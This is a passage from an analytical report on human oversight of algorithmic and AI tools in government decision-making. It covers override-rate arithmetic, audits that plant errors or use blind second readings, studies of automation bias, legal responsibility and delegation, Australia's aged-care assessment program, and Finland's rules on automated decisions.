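A low override rate may mean that officials wave everything through, or that the tool rarely makes a mistake. The arithmetic is simple. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that officials catch and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly reverse. Then:

**Override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f***

In a hypothetical agency, 10% of the AI system's outputs are wrong. If officials override 80% of the wrong outputs and 1% of the correct ones, the override rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 8.9%. The first term is the rate of justified overrides and the second is the rate of mistaken ones.

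An office with an override rate of 0.6%, close to Poland's, could be catching most of its system's errors or very few. If officials never reverse a correct output, they catch 6% of the errors when 10% of outputs are wrong, and 80% when 0.75% are wrong. The table applies these figures to four invented offices with 10,000 outputs each.

| Office | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Correct outputs reversed | Override rate | Wrong results after review |
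|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor tool, careful staff | 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 8.9% | 290 |
| Poor tool, staff who reverse at random | 1,000 | 89 | 801 | 8.9% | 1,712 |
| Poor tool, inattentive staff | 1,000 | 60 | 0 | 0.6% | 940 |
| Good tool, careful staff | 75 | 60 | 0 | 0.6% | 15 |

The last two offices would report identical figures to a regulator, though one leaves 940 people with a wrong result and the other only 15. A high reversal rate can also mislead. Staff who reverse 8.9% of outputs at random look as independent as the careful staff in the first row, but do more harm than if they had accepted every output.

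This is also why a minimum override rate would be a bad target. Managers could meet it by telling staff to reverse more outputs, and staff with the best tool would have to reverse correct ones to comply.

With language models, it is often unclear what counts as an override. A summary of an asylum interview may contain 60 statements. An official who corrects one date and accepts the rest has changed the output, but may have missed a more serious error. An agency would need to count errors in individual statements and give more weight to those that could alter the result.

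### Planted errors and blind readings

To tell apart the two offices with an override rate of 0.6%, somebody has to measure how many errors the staff catch. One way is for an auditor to add outputs that are known to be wrong to the normal workload, without telling staff which ones they are. If the auditor adds 200, the inattentive staff will catch about 12 and the careful staff about 160. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to the X-ray scans that screeners check.

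The auditor should also include outputs that are known to be correct, to see how many staff wrongly reverse. With both shares, and an override rate *r* from the normal workload, the tool's error rate follows from the formula:

***e* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)**

For the first office, this gives (8.9% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) = 10%. If staff reverse correct and wrong outputs equally often, their overrides contain no information about the tool, and the calculation fails because *d* and *f* are equal and the formula divides by zero. The result is also sensitive to small changes in *f* when overrides are rare. In the office with the good tool, if staff reversed 0.5% of correct outputs, an override rate of 0.6% would imply that about 0.13% of outputs were wrong, rather than 0.75%.

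Planted errors must be realistic. Anyone would notice a claimant aged 200, but an insurance payment that the program treats as monthly income is much harder to spot. Past appeals are a good source of realistic errors, though they leave out the kinds that nobody noticed. If a planted refusal passes review, the agency must stop the letter before it reaches a real person.

The other method is a blind second reading. The agency gives a random sample of case files to a second official, who decides each case without seeing the tool's output. In a sample of 400, a reader who was always right would disagree with the tool about 40 times in the inattentive office and three times in the office with the good tool. Real readers make mistakes and differ from one another, so two people should read some of the files blind. If they disagree with each other in 8% of cases, the agency can learn little about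 the tool's quality from a 10% disagreement rate with it.

Blind readings can also help to settle whether an office "draws strongly" on a score, the issue in SCHUFA, because they show roughly what officials would have decided without it. They work even where the law gives officials discretion because, unlike tests with planted errors, they don't require a single correct answer.

Both methods take staff time, and an office that adopted a tool because it had too few caseworkers will be reluctant to have some of them read files twice. But the samples can be small compared with the workload, and an agency without the staff to read 400 files a year is unlikely to be reading thousands properly.

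### What experiments have found

Researchers have used both approaches, and their results conflict. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that gave reason to doubt it.

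In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904, found the same, but people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which came shortly before the experiment, had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but it remains a guess without a comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal.

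These experiments measured whether people trust an algorithm more than a human. Someone who defers equally to both would show no automation bias on this measure but could still accept many wrong outputs.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI support. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias, although the participants' own biases still affected the results. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the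 AI. The participants were not public officials, but the finding is a serious problem for any agency that relies on caseworkers to notice a biased tool.

Evidence from a real public agency is more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child protection hotline in the United States whose staff used a risk score to decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong scores, which had the same effect as planting errors to test the staff. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with information from the calls.

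Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used a version of the blind reading in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). In a randomised trial, a judge saw a risk assessment in some cases but not in others before deciding whether to require cash bail. The assessments did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with either the risk assessment or a language model would have made them less accurate. Newer language models may do better, but the trial method would work just as well with them.

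Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) also found direct evidence of automation bias in people using a language model. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct advice. All 44 had been trained to use AI, so training alone did not protect them. The sample is small and medicine differs from benefits work, but a caseworker with a plausible draft letter faces a similar temptation to accept it.

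People may also accept more of an AI system's errors when correcting them takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions. Those who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. This supports the concern about the Home Office's IPIC tool, which requires an explanation only when officials reject its recommendation. People who were sceptical of AI also found errors more reliably than people who liked it, so agencies that choose enthusiastic staff to test new tools may miss errors.

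Differences between the settings explain some of the conflict. The hotline staff had their own information about each case, whereas the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had to notice a pattern of discrimination that may not be visible in any single case. A caseworker can spot a wrong date of birth in one file, but would need hundreds of files to see that a tool rates foreign applicants too harshly. Agencies should therefore look for discrimination in the results as a whole rather than expect individual reviewers to catch it.

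Rystrøm and colleagues also caution that findings about one kind of AI may not apply to another. An experiment with risk scores is weak evidence of how well officials check several paragraphs of fluent text. An agency cannot learn from any of these studies what share of errors its own staff catch.

### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that rules on human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that they cannot. He argues that requiring oversight that does not work creates a false sense of security and allows agencies to introduce flawed tools that they might otherwise have had to abandon. When a tool then makes a mistake,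 the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

Suppose a council wants to buy a fraud-scoring tool that is wrong in 10% of cases. Councillors might reject the tool if it would refuse claims automatically, but accept it if a caseworker reviews each refusal, without asking how many errors the caseworker will catch. If the caseworker catches only 6% of them, the review has made the purchase acceptable to councillors without making the tool much safer. In the UK, the council might also conclude that, because of the review, it does not owe claimants the safeguards in Article 22C.

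Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had a chance to review the justification and a democratic process approved it.

The hotline study is the best evidence against Green's claim that people cannot oversee AI systems, since the hotline's staff noticed many of the wrong scores. It mainly shows that the claim is too general. It does not rule out his proposal, under which an agency with similar results could present them as evidence and an agency without any would have to produce some.

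Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI*, accepts that human overseers are often unreliable but would redesign oversight rather than make it less central to regulation. He distinguishes people who help make a decision from people who correct it afterwards, because the two groups need different support. He also wants institutions to check the overseers, because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. His position is closer to Green's than it first appears, since both want someone to test whether the reviewer does any good.

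Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that legislatures and courts have the capacity or insight to supervise these systems well. Haim prefers internal rules that structure how officials use an output to a requirement that a human stay involved. An agency is better placed than a court to plant errors to test whether officials catch them, or to change a screen that makes it slow to reject an output. But Haim also lists misaligned incentives among the obstacles to internal governance, and an agency that saves money whenever a wrong refusal goes unnoticed has little reason to look for one. Internal testing is more credible if the agency has to give the results to someone outside it.

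Green demands evidence before a tool enters use, but nobody can observe how staff use a system that is not yet running. The same problem arose with AMAS, the Austrian job-seeker model. A pilot with planted errors would partly solve it. Advisers could have assessed real job-seekers with a few dozen deliberately wrong scores mixed in, while a colleague stood ready to correct any they missed. The court would then have had a rough figure for how many of the errors the advisers caught, although people tend to be more careful during a pilot than after years of use under a heavy workload.

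## Who answers when the system's role is unclear

Green warned that an agency and its vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch a tool's mistakes. The official can pass the blame on just as easily. Suppose a benefits office refuses every claim with a fraud score above 80 unless a supervisor approves it. Its program mistakes a woman's one-off insurance payment for undeclared income and gives her a score of 82, and a caseworker signs the refusal.

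### What each party can say

The caseworker can say that she followed the office's rule. She could not see what had produced the score, and she had no authority to approve the claim by herself.

The team that set the threshold never saw the claim. It can say it chose 80 to give the office a manageable number of suspicious files and expected caseworkers to notice the honest claimants among them.

The supplier can point to its contract, which describes the score as information and leaves the customer to decide how to use it. SCHUFA made the same argument about the banks that bought its credit scores.

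The head of the agency can say that caseworkers decide all claims under the office's written policy, and that a caseworker signed this one.

All four accounts may be true, even though nobody checked the woman's income, but they rest on different views of the score. If the score was only advice, the caseworker should have examined the claim. If it settled the claim, the people who bought the tool and set the threshold made the important choices. While the score's status is unclear, each party can pick the view that suits it. The parties rarely have to defend these views in front of each other, because the agency argues in court, the caseworker answers to her manager and the supplier argues over its contract.

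The caseworker has the best excuse, because the office took away the information and authority she needed. The head of the agency could have changed the rule, the contract and the policy, and so has the weakest excuse.

### Legal responsibility and the power to correct

The law settles part of this dispute. Huq writes that when AI assists an official, the public authority remains legally responsible for the decision. The woman can therefore challenge the refusal without first proving which of the four parties made the mistake. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, Bateman (2019) adds that public law by default attributes the use of a statutory power to a human who bears political and social responsibility for it. He thinks lawyers should doubt that an agency can automate such a power until it meets the standards that come with that responsibility.

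But being legally responsible for a refusal does not mean being able to explain or correct it. In the woman's case, these abilities lie with different people:

| Party | Answers to her in court | Can explain the score | Can reverse her refusal | Can prevent the next one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | No | No | Only if a supervisor agrees | No |
| Threshold team | No | Only why 80 is the limit | No | Partly, by moving the limit |
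| Supplier | Usually not | Yes, if it kept the data | No | Yes, by fixing the program |
| Agency head | Yes, on the agency's behalf | Only with the supplier's help | Yes | Yes |

The agency may lose in court, pay the woman and still not know that the program misreads insurance payments. The supplier could find the error in an afternoon but may never hear about the case. The agency has also promised claimants explanations that only the supplier can give. An agency can address both problems when it buys the system, by requiring the supplier to keep the data behind each score, explain any score on request and correct errors by a deadline.

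The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* points out that an authority also faces a legal risk if it cannot explain where its key data came from or how good they are, because it may struggle to defend a decision based on them.

### Delegation: the Carltona principle

When Parliament gives a power to one person, only that person can normally use it. English law makes a large exception for government departments, known as the Carltona principle. During the Second World War, officials requisitioned a food company's factory under a power that belonged to the Commissioners of Works. The company objected that an assistant secretary had made the decision and the commissioners had never considered it. In 1943, the Court of Appeal held that the requisition was lawful. Ministers have too many powers to use each one personally, so an official's decision counts as the minister's own,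 but the minister must answer to Parliament for that decision and for choosing a suitable official.

This arrangement assumes that the minister can question, instruct and discipline the official. A program fits that assumption badly, because nobody can ask it on Parliament's behalf why it flagged a particular claimant as suspicious. But if an agency describes the program as advisory, the principle may never apply. The caseworker has the power to decide and signs the letter, so formally nobody has delegated anything.

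*Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* (Butler, 2025) traces the rule against delegation to the needs of government in 1940s Britain. The rule's stated purpose was to keep discretion with the proper decision-makers and so keep them politically accountable. Butler argues that it has since come to allow a great deal of delegation, and that it faces serious challenges in accommodating algorithms.

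Much of the delegation happens while a system is being built. In a talk at the University of Cambridge Faculty of Law (2024), Butler argued that public authorities often leave important design choices to the developers they hire, which can undermine accountability and democratic oversight. He accepted that officials may sometimes be right to defer to developers' expertise. The difficulty is separating technical choices from political ones. A supplier's engineers know better than a benefits official which statistical method to use. But deciding how many honest claimants an office may wrongly suspect to catch one fraudster is a policy choice, even if it becomes a number in the program's settings.

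Cobbe's *Administrative law and the machines of government* (2019) cites older cases that come closer to the problem of a score that settles claims. In 1921, a court struck down a council's rule that cinemas could show only films approved by the film industry's board of censors, because the council had handed its power to the board. A few years later, another court upheld a very similar rule because the council had kept the right to make exceptions. The benefits office's rule looks like the later one, since a supervisor can agree to approve a claim, but if supervisors never do, there is no exception in practice.

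A planning case from 1970 suggests that judges may look at who decides in practice. A housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to dig for gravel on certain farmland whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court held that he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A claimant could make the same argument about a caseworker who refuses whenever the score exceeds 80.

Oswald (2018), quoted in Zerilli's slides on algorithms and public law, distinguishes two forms of the problem. Staff who rely unthinkingly on their own agency's algorithm may unlawfully fetter the agency's discretion, which means they bind it to a fixed rule where the law requires it to consider each case. If an outside company developed or runs the algorithm, the agency may have unlawfully delegated the decision. Either argument could defeat the claim that the caseworker decided. But the claimant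 has to prove that staff relied unthinkingly on the algorithm's score, and the agency holds the evidence.

### The duty to inquire: what does a score of 82 mean?

An agency that blames its supplier can still be asked what it checked before relying on the tool. In English law, this falls under the duty to inquire from the Tameside schools case, where Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. For an AI tool, Huq would include information about its reliability.

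An invented example shows why this could matter. A fraud tool scores 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. It gives a score above 80 to 160 of the fraudulent claims and to 490 of the 9,800 honest ones. The supplier can truthfully advertise that the tool catches 80% of fraud and clears 95% of honest people. But of the 650 claimants who score above 80, 490 are honest:

490 ÷ 650 = 75%

A caseworker who reads a score of 82 as an 82% chance of fraud would be badly wrong. An office that refuses all 650 claims without these figures does not know the most important fact about its own rule. It could have asked the supplier for the figures or tested the tool on past cases.

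The duty to investigate has limits. Huq cites the case over where to rebury King Richard III, in which the court held that the authority itself mainly decides how much to investigate. A claimant must show that the missing information was so central that deciding without it was irrational. Huq also cites a case about migrants whom the Home Office refused permission to settle, in which the court said that the wider an authority's discretion is, the more important it is to have the relevant information. This helps a person whose claim depends on an official's judgement more than one whose claim depends on a fixed rule.

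Huq reports that Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, wants judges to make the duty more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig doubts that the usual irrationality test is strict enough and suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing test is flexible enough, because what an authority needs to know already depends on the power it is using and how heavily it relies on the system.

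A judge who applies the usual test and one who follows Craig's approach would probably agree about an office that bought a tool and asked no questions about it. They might disagree about an office that has a short report from the supplier showing good average results but no figures for, say, people with irregular incomes. The first judge could easily accept the report, while the second could ask why the office had not tested the tool on claimants like the one in court. Craig's approach seems better when someone may lose their home, though it would require judges to assess technical evidence they rarely see today.

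The duty also falls on the authority as a whole. If head office had an excellent test report, the authority would have made its inquiries, even if the caseworker signing the refusals had never read the report and misunderstood the score.

### Reasons that a language model wrote

A letter gives an official's real reasons if she held them when she decided, even if a language model wrote it. Officials have always signed letters that other people drafted.

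A claimant could receive the same refusal letter in three different situations. In the first, a caseworker decides that the claimant's savings are too high and asks a model to turn her note into a letter, so the letter gives her actual reason. In the second, she refuses the claim because of a fraud score and asks the model to justify the refusal from the file. The model may then produce a plausible reason that played no part in her decision. In the third, the model drafts both the result and the reasons, and they become hers only if she checks them against the file and agrees.

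Nevada planned to have a model draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) describes how the tool would read hearing transcripts and evidence, then recommend approving, denying or modifying a claim and provide its own analysis. The state expected this to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft and sign it if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would have to revise it and the department would investigate the discrepancy, so disagreeing would take more work than agreeing, as with the Home Office's IPIC tool.

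Five minutes is very little time to check a transcript, and a missed mistake could be hard to correct later. Pasquale cites experts who warn that a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's. If the model invents a fact and the referee signs, that fact becomes a finding the court may have to respect.

Pasquale argues that some decisions require a person to think about the case. His stronger argument is that the law sometimes assigns that thinking to a particular person, however well somebody else could do it. He also argues that a model merely predicts words and lacks a law clerk's experience of the world, but this argument is weaker because a good model may well analyse a file better than a tired referee.

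He takes this from *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a development on land that First Nations women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider people's representations, but he relied on a summary of them. Justice Kiefel held that "a mere summary of them cannot suffice", because the minister would be considering someone else's view of the representations. A summary by a language model would have the same defect. But the judgment concerned a duty the minister could not delegate, so it does not show that every caseworker must read every page. Pasquale himself thinks it would be excessive to require a minister to read all 700-plus pages submitted in a later case, as long as the minister considers the main arguments.

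Fluent drafts also weaken the check that Canadian judges use in visa cases, which is whether the written reasons deal with the important evidence. A language model can easily write a paragraph about every document in the file, including those the officer never opened, so a better draft is weaker evidence of what the officer did.

Sinclair (2025), in *Struggling to Combat the Code*, asks whether source code and training data could serve as reasons. They might help an expert find a fault, but few claimants could learn from them why an official refused their claim.

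An agency could have officials write two or three sentences of their own before they see a draft, and keep that note with the file. A court could then compare the note with the letter. Writing the note would use up some of the time the tool saves, and a hurried official might write the same sentences every time. The note and letter together would still be better evidence than a polished letter alone.

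### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on a human operator who had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

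One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Much of the public discussion afterwards focused on their errors. Elish argues that designers had created a situation in which a mistake was likely, though she doesn't deny that operators make mistakes.

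A caseworker who must catch errors in scores she cannot examine is in a similar position. But the public may not blame her as readily as Elish's argument suggests, and experiments on this question have had conflicting results.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about fatal accidents involving cars that a human and a machine drove together. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. This supports Elish's argument, because a case where an official misses a system's wrong score resembles one where both drivers make errors.

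Doctors may face a different incentive. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) presented 2,000 American adults with cases in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose and the patient came to harm. Participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting advice to give the standard treatment than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give an unusual treatment did not similarly protect doctors. If the public judged caseworkers the same way, following an ordinary recommendation would often be safer for them.

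The experiments closest to public administration found no such pattern. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy asked representative samples of Americans about judges who received advice from an algorithm. Overall, agreeing or disagreeing with the advice did not change how much participants blamed a judge, and the effect of algorithmic advice did not differ significantly from that of other advice. However, participants blamed judges more if they thought the judges had abdicated their responsibility by agreeing.

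People may expect more independence from judges, so these results may not apply to benefits officials. All three studies also measured public opinion, but a caseworker is more likely to worry about her supervisor, who sees every exception she requests but may never hear about a wrongly refused claimant. An office can create this pressure even if the public would not blame her.

### Australia's aged-care tool: an assessor who cannot change the result

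Since November 2025, a computer program has set the level of ongoing home support that older Australians receive under the Support at Home scheme. An assessor records a person's health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), and the program assigns one of eight funding levels. The program uses fixed rules, according to *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by Australia's national auditor, the ANAO. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* reports that the rules come from section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025.

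The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has described the program's role inconsistently. Its *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) includes an internal email from 14 October 2025 stating that assessment delegates, the officials who approve services after an assessment, decide on the levels. In talking points from about two weeks later, the department called the program's result a "recommendation". But a notice for assessors planned for 31 October told them not to use the override function to change a person's level of ongoing home support, for example from 3 to 4. They could still depart from the result to recommend certain short-term services or residential care.

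The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions*, published in December 2025, lists the level of ongoing home support among the department's automated decisions. This is the most accurate description, because a person who has to accept a recommendation isn't meaningfully deciding.

Ministers still emphasise the human role. Egan (2026) reports in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* that Sam Rae, the aged care minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input". That is true because the program needs the assessor's answers, but supplying them is different from deciding what follows from them. The UK regulator's draft guidance does not count data entry as human involvement.

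Suppose the program places a man at level 3, and his assessor is convinced he needs level 5. Neither the assessor nor the delegate can raise the level, although the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026) still has a section on how a delegate records a decision.

The System Governor, who heads the department, formally has the power to help. *Automating administrative processes*, a guide to the new law from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, states that the System Governor is responsible for the program's decisions and can override one that "isn't correct". The guide does not explain whether that includes a level that is too low for the man's needs even though the program applied the rules properly.

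This uncertainty matters because the law requires officials to set levels by the method in the rules. Someone working out the man's level by hand would presumably have to use the same method and reach level 3 again.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, writes in The New Daily's *We said 'never again' after Robodebt* that a review does not solve this problem. She says a reviewer in the department or at the Administrative Review Tribunal can only order another assessment, after which the program decides again. Chaney is a critic of the system, and the official guide gives the System Governor a power to override. But if she is right about reviewers, a review can correct only mistakes made in the assessment.

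If the assessor wrongly recorded that the man can shower alone, a new assessment will correct that answer and may raise his level. But if all the answers were right and the rules give too little weight to his condition, the same answers will produce level 3 again, so he could win his review and gain nothing. He would also have to wait for the new assessment. The average wait for an assessment in October 2025 was 53.5 days, according to ANAO, though a repeat assessment may be quicker.

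An assessor who can foresee the result might record the man as frailer than he is to reach level 5. That would also be an override, but it would leave no trace and make the department's data less reliable.

Responsibility for the missing override is also hard to assign. HelloCare (2025) reports that official guidance from May 2025 allowed assessors to accept or adjust the result. But a Senate inquiry heard that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. If both reports are right, the government had already decided to remove this power when the guidance was issued. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, told HelloCare (2026) that the group had intended the tool to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments.

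The consultants also have an answer, because they assessed the data for a more modest use than the one the program now has. The department hired the firm Taylor Fry to review data from a 2023 trial with 22,002 assessments. In its report, among the documents released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, the firm mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding assessments without directly determining funding. Taylor Fry expressly left out whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and urged the department not to rely solely on its opinion.

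In October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that, in the Ombudsman's view, current law gives assessors no authority to replace the program's decisions, so the February amendments to the classification rules had not restored that power. The department defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 later assessments, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The investigation is strong evidence that a remedy was lacking, but it did not test whether the levels were clinically right or how often they were wrong.

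The department has a reasonable case for uniform rules. Funding is limited, and if assessors could raise levels freely, a person's support might depend on which assessor visited. But an override can be limited. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute a decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. If delegates had to record their reasons, the department could also learn where its rules fail.

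After more than 1,000 people asked for a review, Rae conceded that the government would allow reviews in extenuating circumstances, according to AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*. The opposition wants to go further and introduced a bill in June 2026 to restore the assessors' override, HelloCare (2026) reports. According to the campaign petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the lower house. In November, a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the program, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

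The government expects to open its review route in January 2027 and to publish an independent review of the program in the first half of that year. The man at level 3 would benefit from the new route only if the reviewer can set a different level. If the reviewer can only send him back for another assessment, the program will still determine his level.

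## Laws that say in advance whether a system decides or assists

Australia's health department called the result of its aged-care program a "recommendation" in one document and an automated decision in another. A legislature can avoid this confusion by defining a system's role before anyone uses it. In Finland, an authority must issue a formal decision before it lets software decide cases on its own. Germany and Italy limit what software may decide, and Australian statutes name an office-holder who is responsible for the computer's decisions.

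### Why Finland needed a law

Finnish authorities automated decisions before they had a legal basis for doing so. The tax authority and Kela, the social insurance institution, had used software to decide cases for years. According to a 2024 report from the Nordic Council of Ministers, Finnish law neither prohibited nor authorised this. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who supervises public authorities, opened an inquiry into automated tax decisions in 2018 and found them unlawful because no law authorised them.

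Parliament also had to settle who is personally responsible when a program decides. Finnish officials can face criminal charges or claims for damages over how they use public power, and the constitution treats this liability as a condition of using that power. If a program refuses a claim by itself, it is hard to identify a liable official. The new law therefore had to hold people responsible for earlier steps, such as writing the program's rules and approving its use.

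The law took effect on 1 May 2023 and has two parts. A new chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act determines which matters software may decide. A new chapter of the Act on Information Management in Public Administration governs how an authority documents, tests and introduces the system. Authorities that already used automated decisions had 18 months to comply.

### What software may decide in Finland

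Under Finland's Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex, 2003), a decision is automated if it concludes a case and no person has reviewed and approved it. Software may make such a decision if the case requires no individual judgement, or if an official has already made the necessary judgements.

The government's explanatory notes interpret this generously. Software may decide a case when the answer follows clearly from the law and the facts, or when the law leaves much room for interpretation but the authority always decides cases of that type in the same way.

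Suppose a law lets an office accept a late application if the applicant had "a valid reason", and officials have accepted every late application from someone who was in hospital on the deadline. The office could have its program accept these applications automatically and send all other late ones to an official. The program would then apply a judgement that officials had made in advance.

Somebody must still judge which cases are alike. The Nordic Council of Ministers' report calls this "meta-consideration", meaning the decision whether a matter needs individual consideration. If the office treats a planned one-day appointment as a hospital stay, it has used discretion in setting the program's rules rather than in deciding an applicant's case. The report warns that questionable choices of this kind could become routine with little supervision. Early drafts of the law gave a national information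 management board more power to check automated systems, but the final law left out some of those powers, and the board has very limited means of forcing an authority to comply.

The law also excludes machine learning from fully automated decisions, because a person must write the rules for them in advance, based on the law. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, says it does not use AI that learns for automated decisions and that officials take over any case that needs further investigation.

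A person who receives an automated decision must be able to demand a full correction free of charge, and a human must normally handle the request. This does not apply if the decision grants what the person asked for and affects nobody else. Parliament made an exception for tax and customs, where software may also decide some of these requests.

Within these limits, Finnish Customs automated about 13.4 million of its roughly 13.7 million decisions in 2024, or 98%. Almost all of the automated decisions granted what the customer had asked for. If Customs does not accept a declaration, an official hears the customer and decides. This is close to Sheehy and Ng's proposal that a human review every negative result.

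Finnish Customs makes an exception when a customer does nothing before a time limit runs out, and lets software cancel the declaration. Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly turned a query into a debt when the person didn't respond. The Finnish rule does much less harm because the customer can submit a new declaration.

The Finnish rules might have exposed Robodebt's central mistake earlier. They require an authority to document how its program investigates a case adequately and why the program's rules are lawful, so somebody would have had to explain in writing how an annual income figure could prove what a person earned in a particular fortnight. A careless authority could still have approved a bad explanation, but investigators would have known who wrote it.

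### One deployment decision: employment statements

A Finnish authority puts an automated procedure into use through a published deployment decision, which sets out the procedure's legal basis. Finnish Customs' decisions also include the reasons, the underlying documents, the starting date, the decision-maker's name and a contact for questions.

The KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) contains one such decision. The centre, a state agency that supports Finland's employment services, approved an automated procedure for employment statements on 14 October 2024, shortly before the transition period ended. The authorities issue these statements at the start and end of a person's job search, and Kela or an unemployment fund then uses them to decide whether to pay unemployment benefit.

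The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. A jobseeker begins an online declaration and learns that software may resolve the matter.
2. The program checks whether the case meets the conditions for automation. One possible warning sign is a discrepancy between what the jobseeker declares and what the authorities already know.
3. If the case needs individual judgement, an official deals with that part.
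4. Otherwise, the program applies its rules and issues the statement, which discloses that it was automated.

Suppose a man declares that his job ended on 3 March, but the authorities' records show 10 March. A selection rule could send his case to an official, who would ask him about the dates. Without one, the program might use the wrong date, so the rules that select cases for human attention matter as much as those that produce the statement.

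For at least five years after a case closes, the KEHA Centre must be able to show which rules the program applied and at which stages an official was involved. Canadian visa applicants who challenge the Chinook software lack this kind of evidence. Such evidence would also have revealed the 90 unread refusals in Office C, the fictional benefits office.

The deployment decision gives less information about the procedure's quality. It lists the processing rules and quality-control plans among its supporting documents but does not reproduce them. It describes the procedure as thoroughly tested without giving an error rate. A jobseeker can learn from it that the software uses fixed rules, but not which rule produced his statement.

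The decision names Matias Vainio, a head of unit, who presented the proposal, and Jaakko Westerlund, a director of department, who approved it. It does not name the people the KEHA Centre has appointed to handle quality and errors. If the program later misreads thousands of dates, an investigator can at least start with the two officials who put it into use.

Jobseekers cannot appeal against the deployment decision or an employment statement. However, they can ask the employment authority to reconsider the statement, or they can challenge the benefit decision that follows. The statement therefore looks like a preparatory act, but Finnish law still applies its rules on automated decisions to it. This is an advantage of the Finnish approach, because an automated step can reduce somebody's income even when another body makes the final decision.

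The right to reconsideration matters more because the statement and the benefit decision come from different bodies. If Kela refuses to pay because of a wrong date in the statement, the man needs someone at the employment authority who can correct the date, and an appeal against Kela's refusal would not be enough by itself. Under Finnish law, the correction must generally come from the authority that made the automated decision or from one that shares responsibility for the data.

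### A draft for an officer falls outside the rules

These rules do not apply when an officer has to approve the result. PRH, Finland's patent and registration office, says its software also drafts decisions, which an officer checks and finalises. PRH does not count this as automated decision-making under the Administrative Procedure Act.

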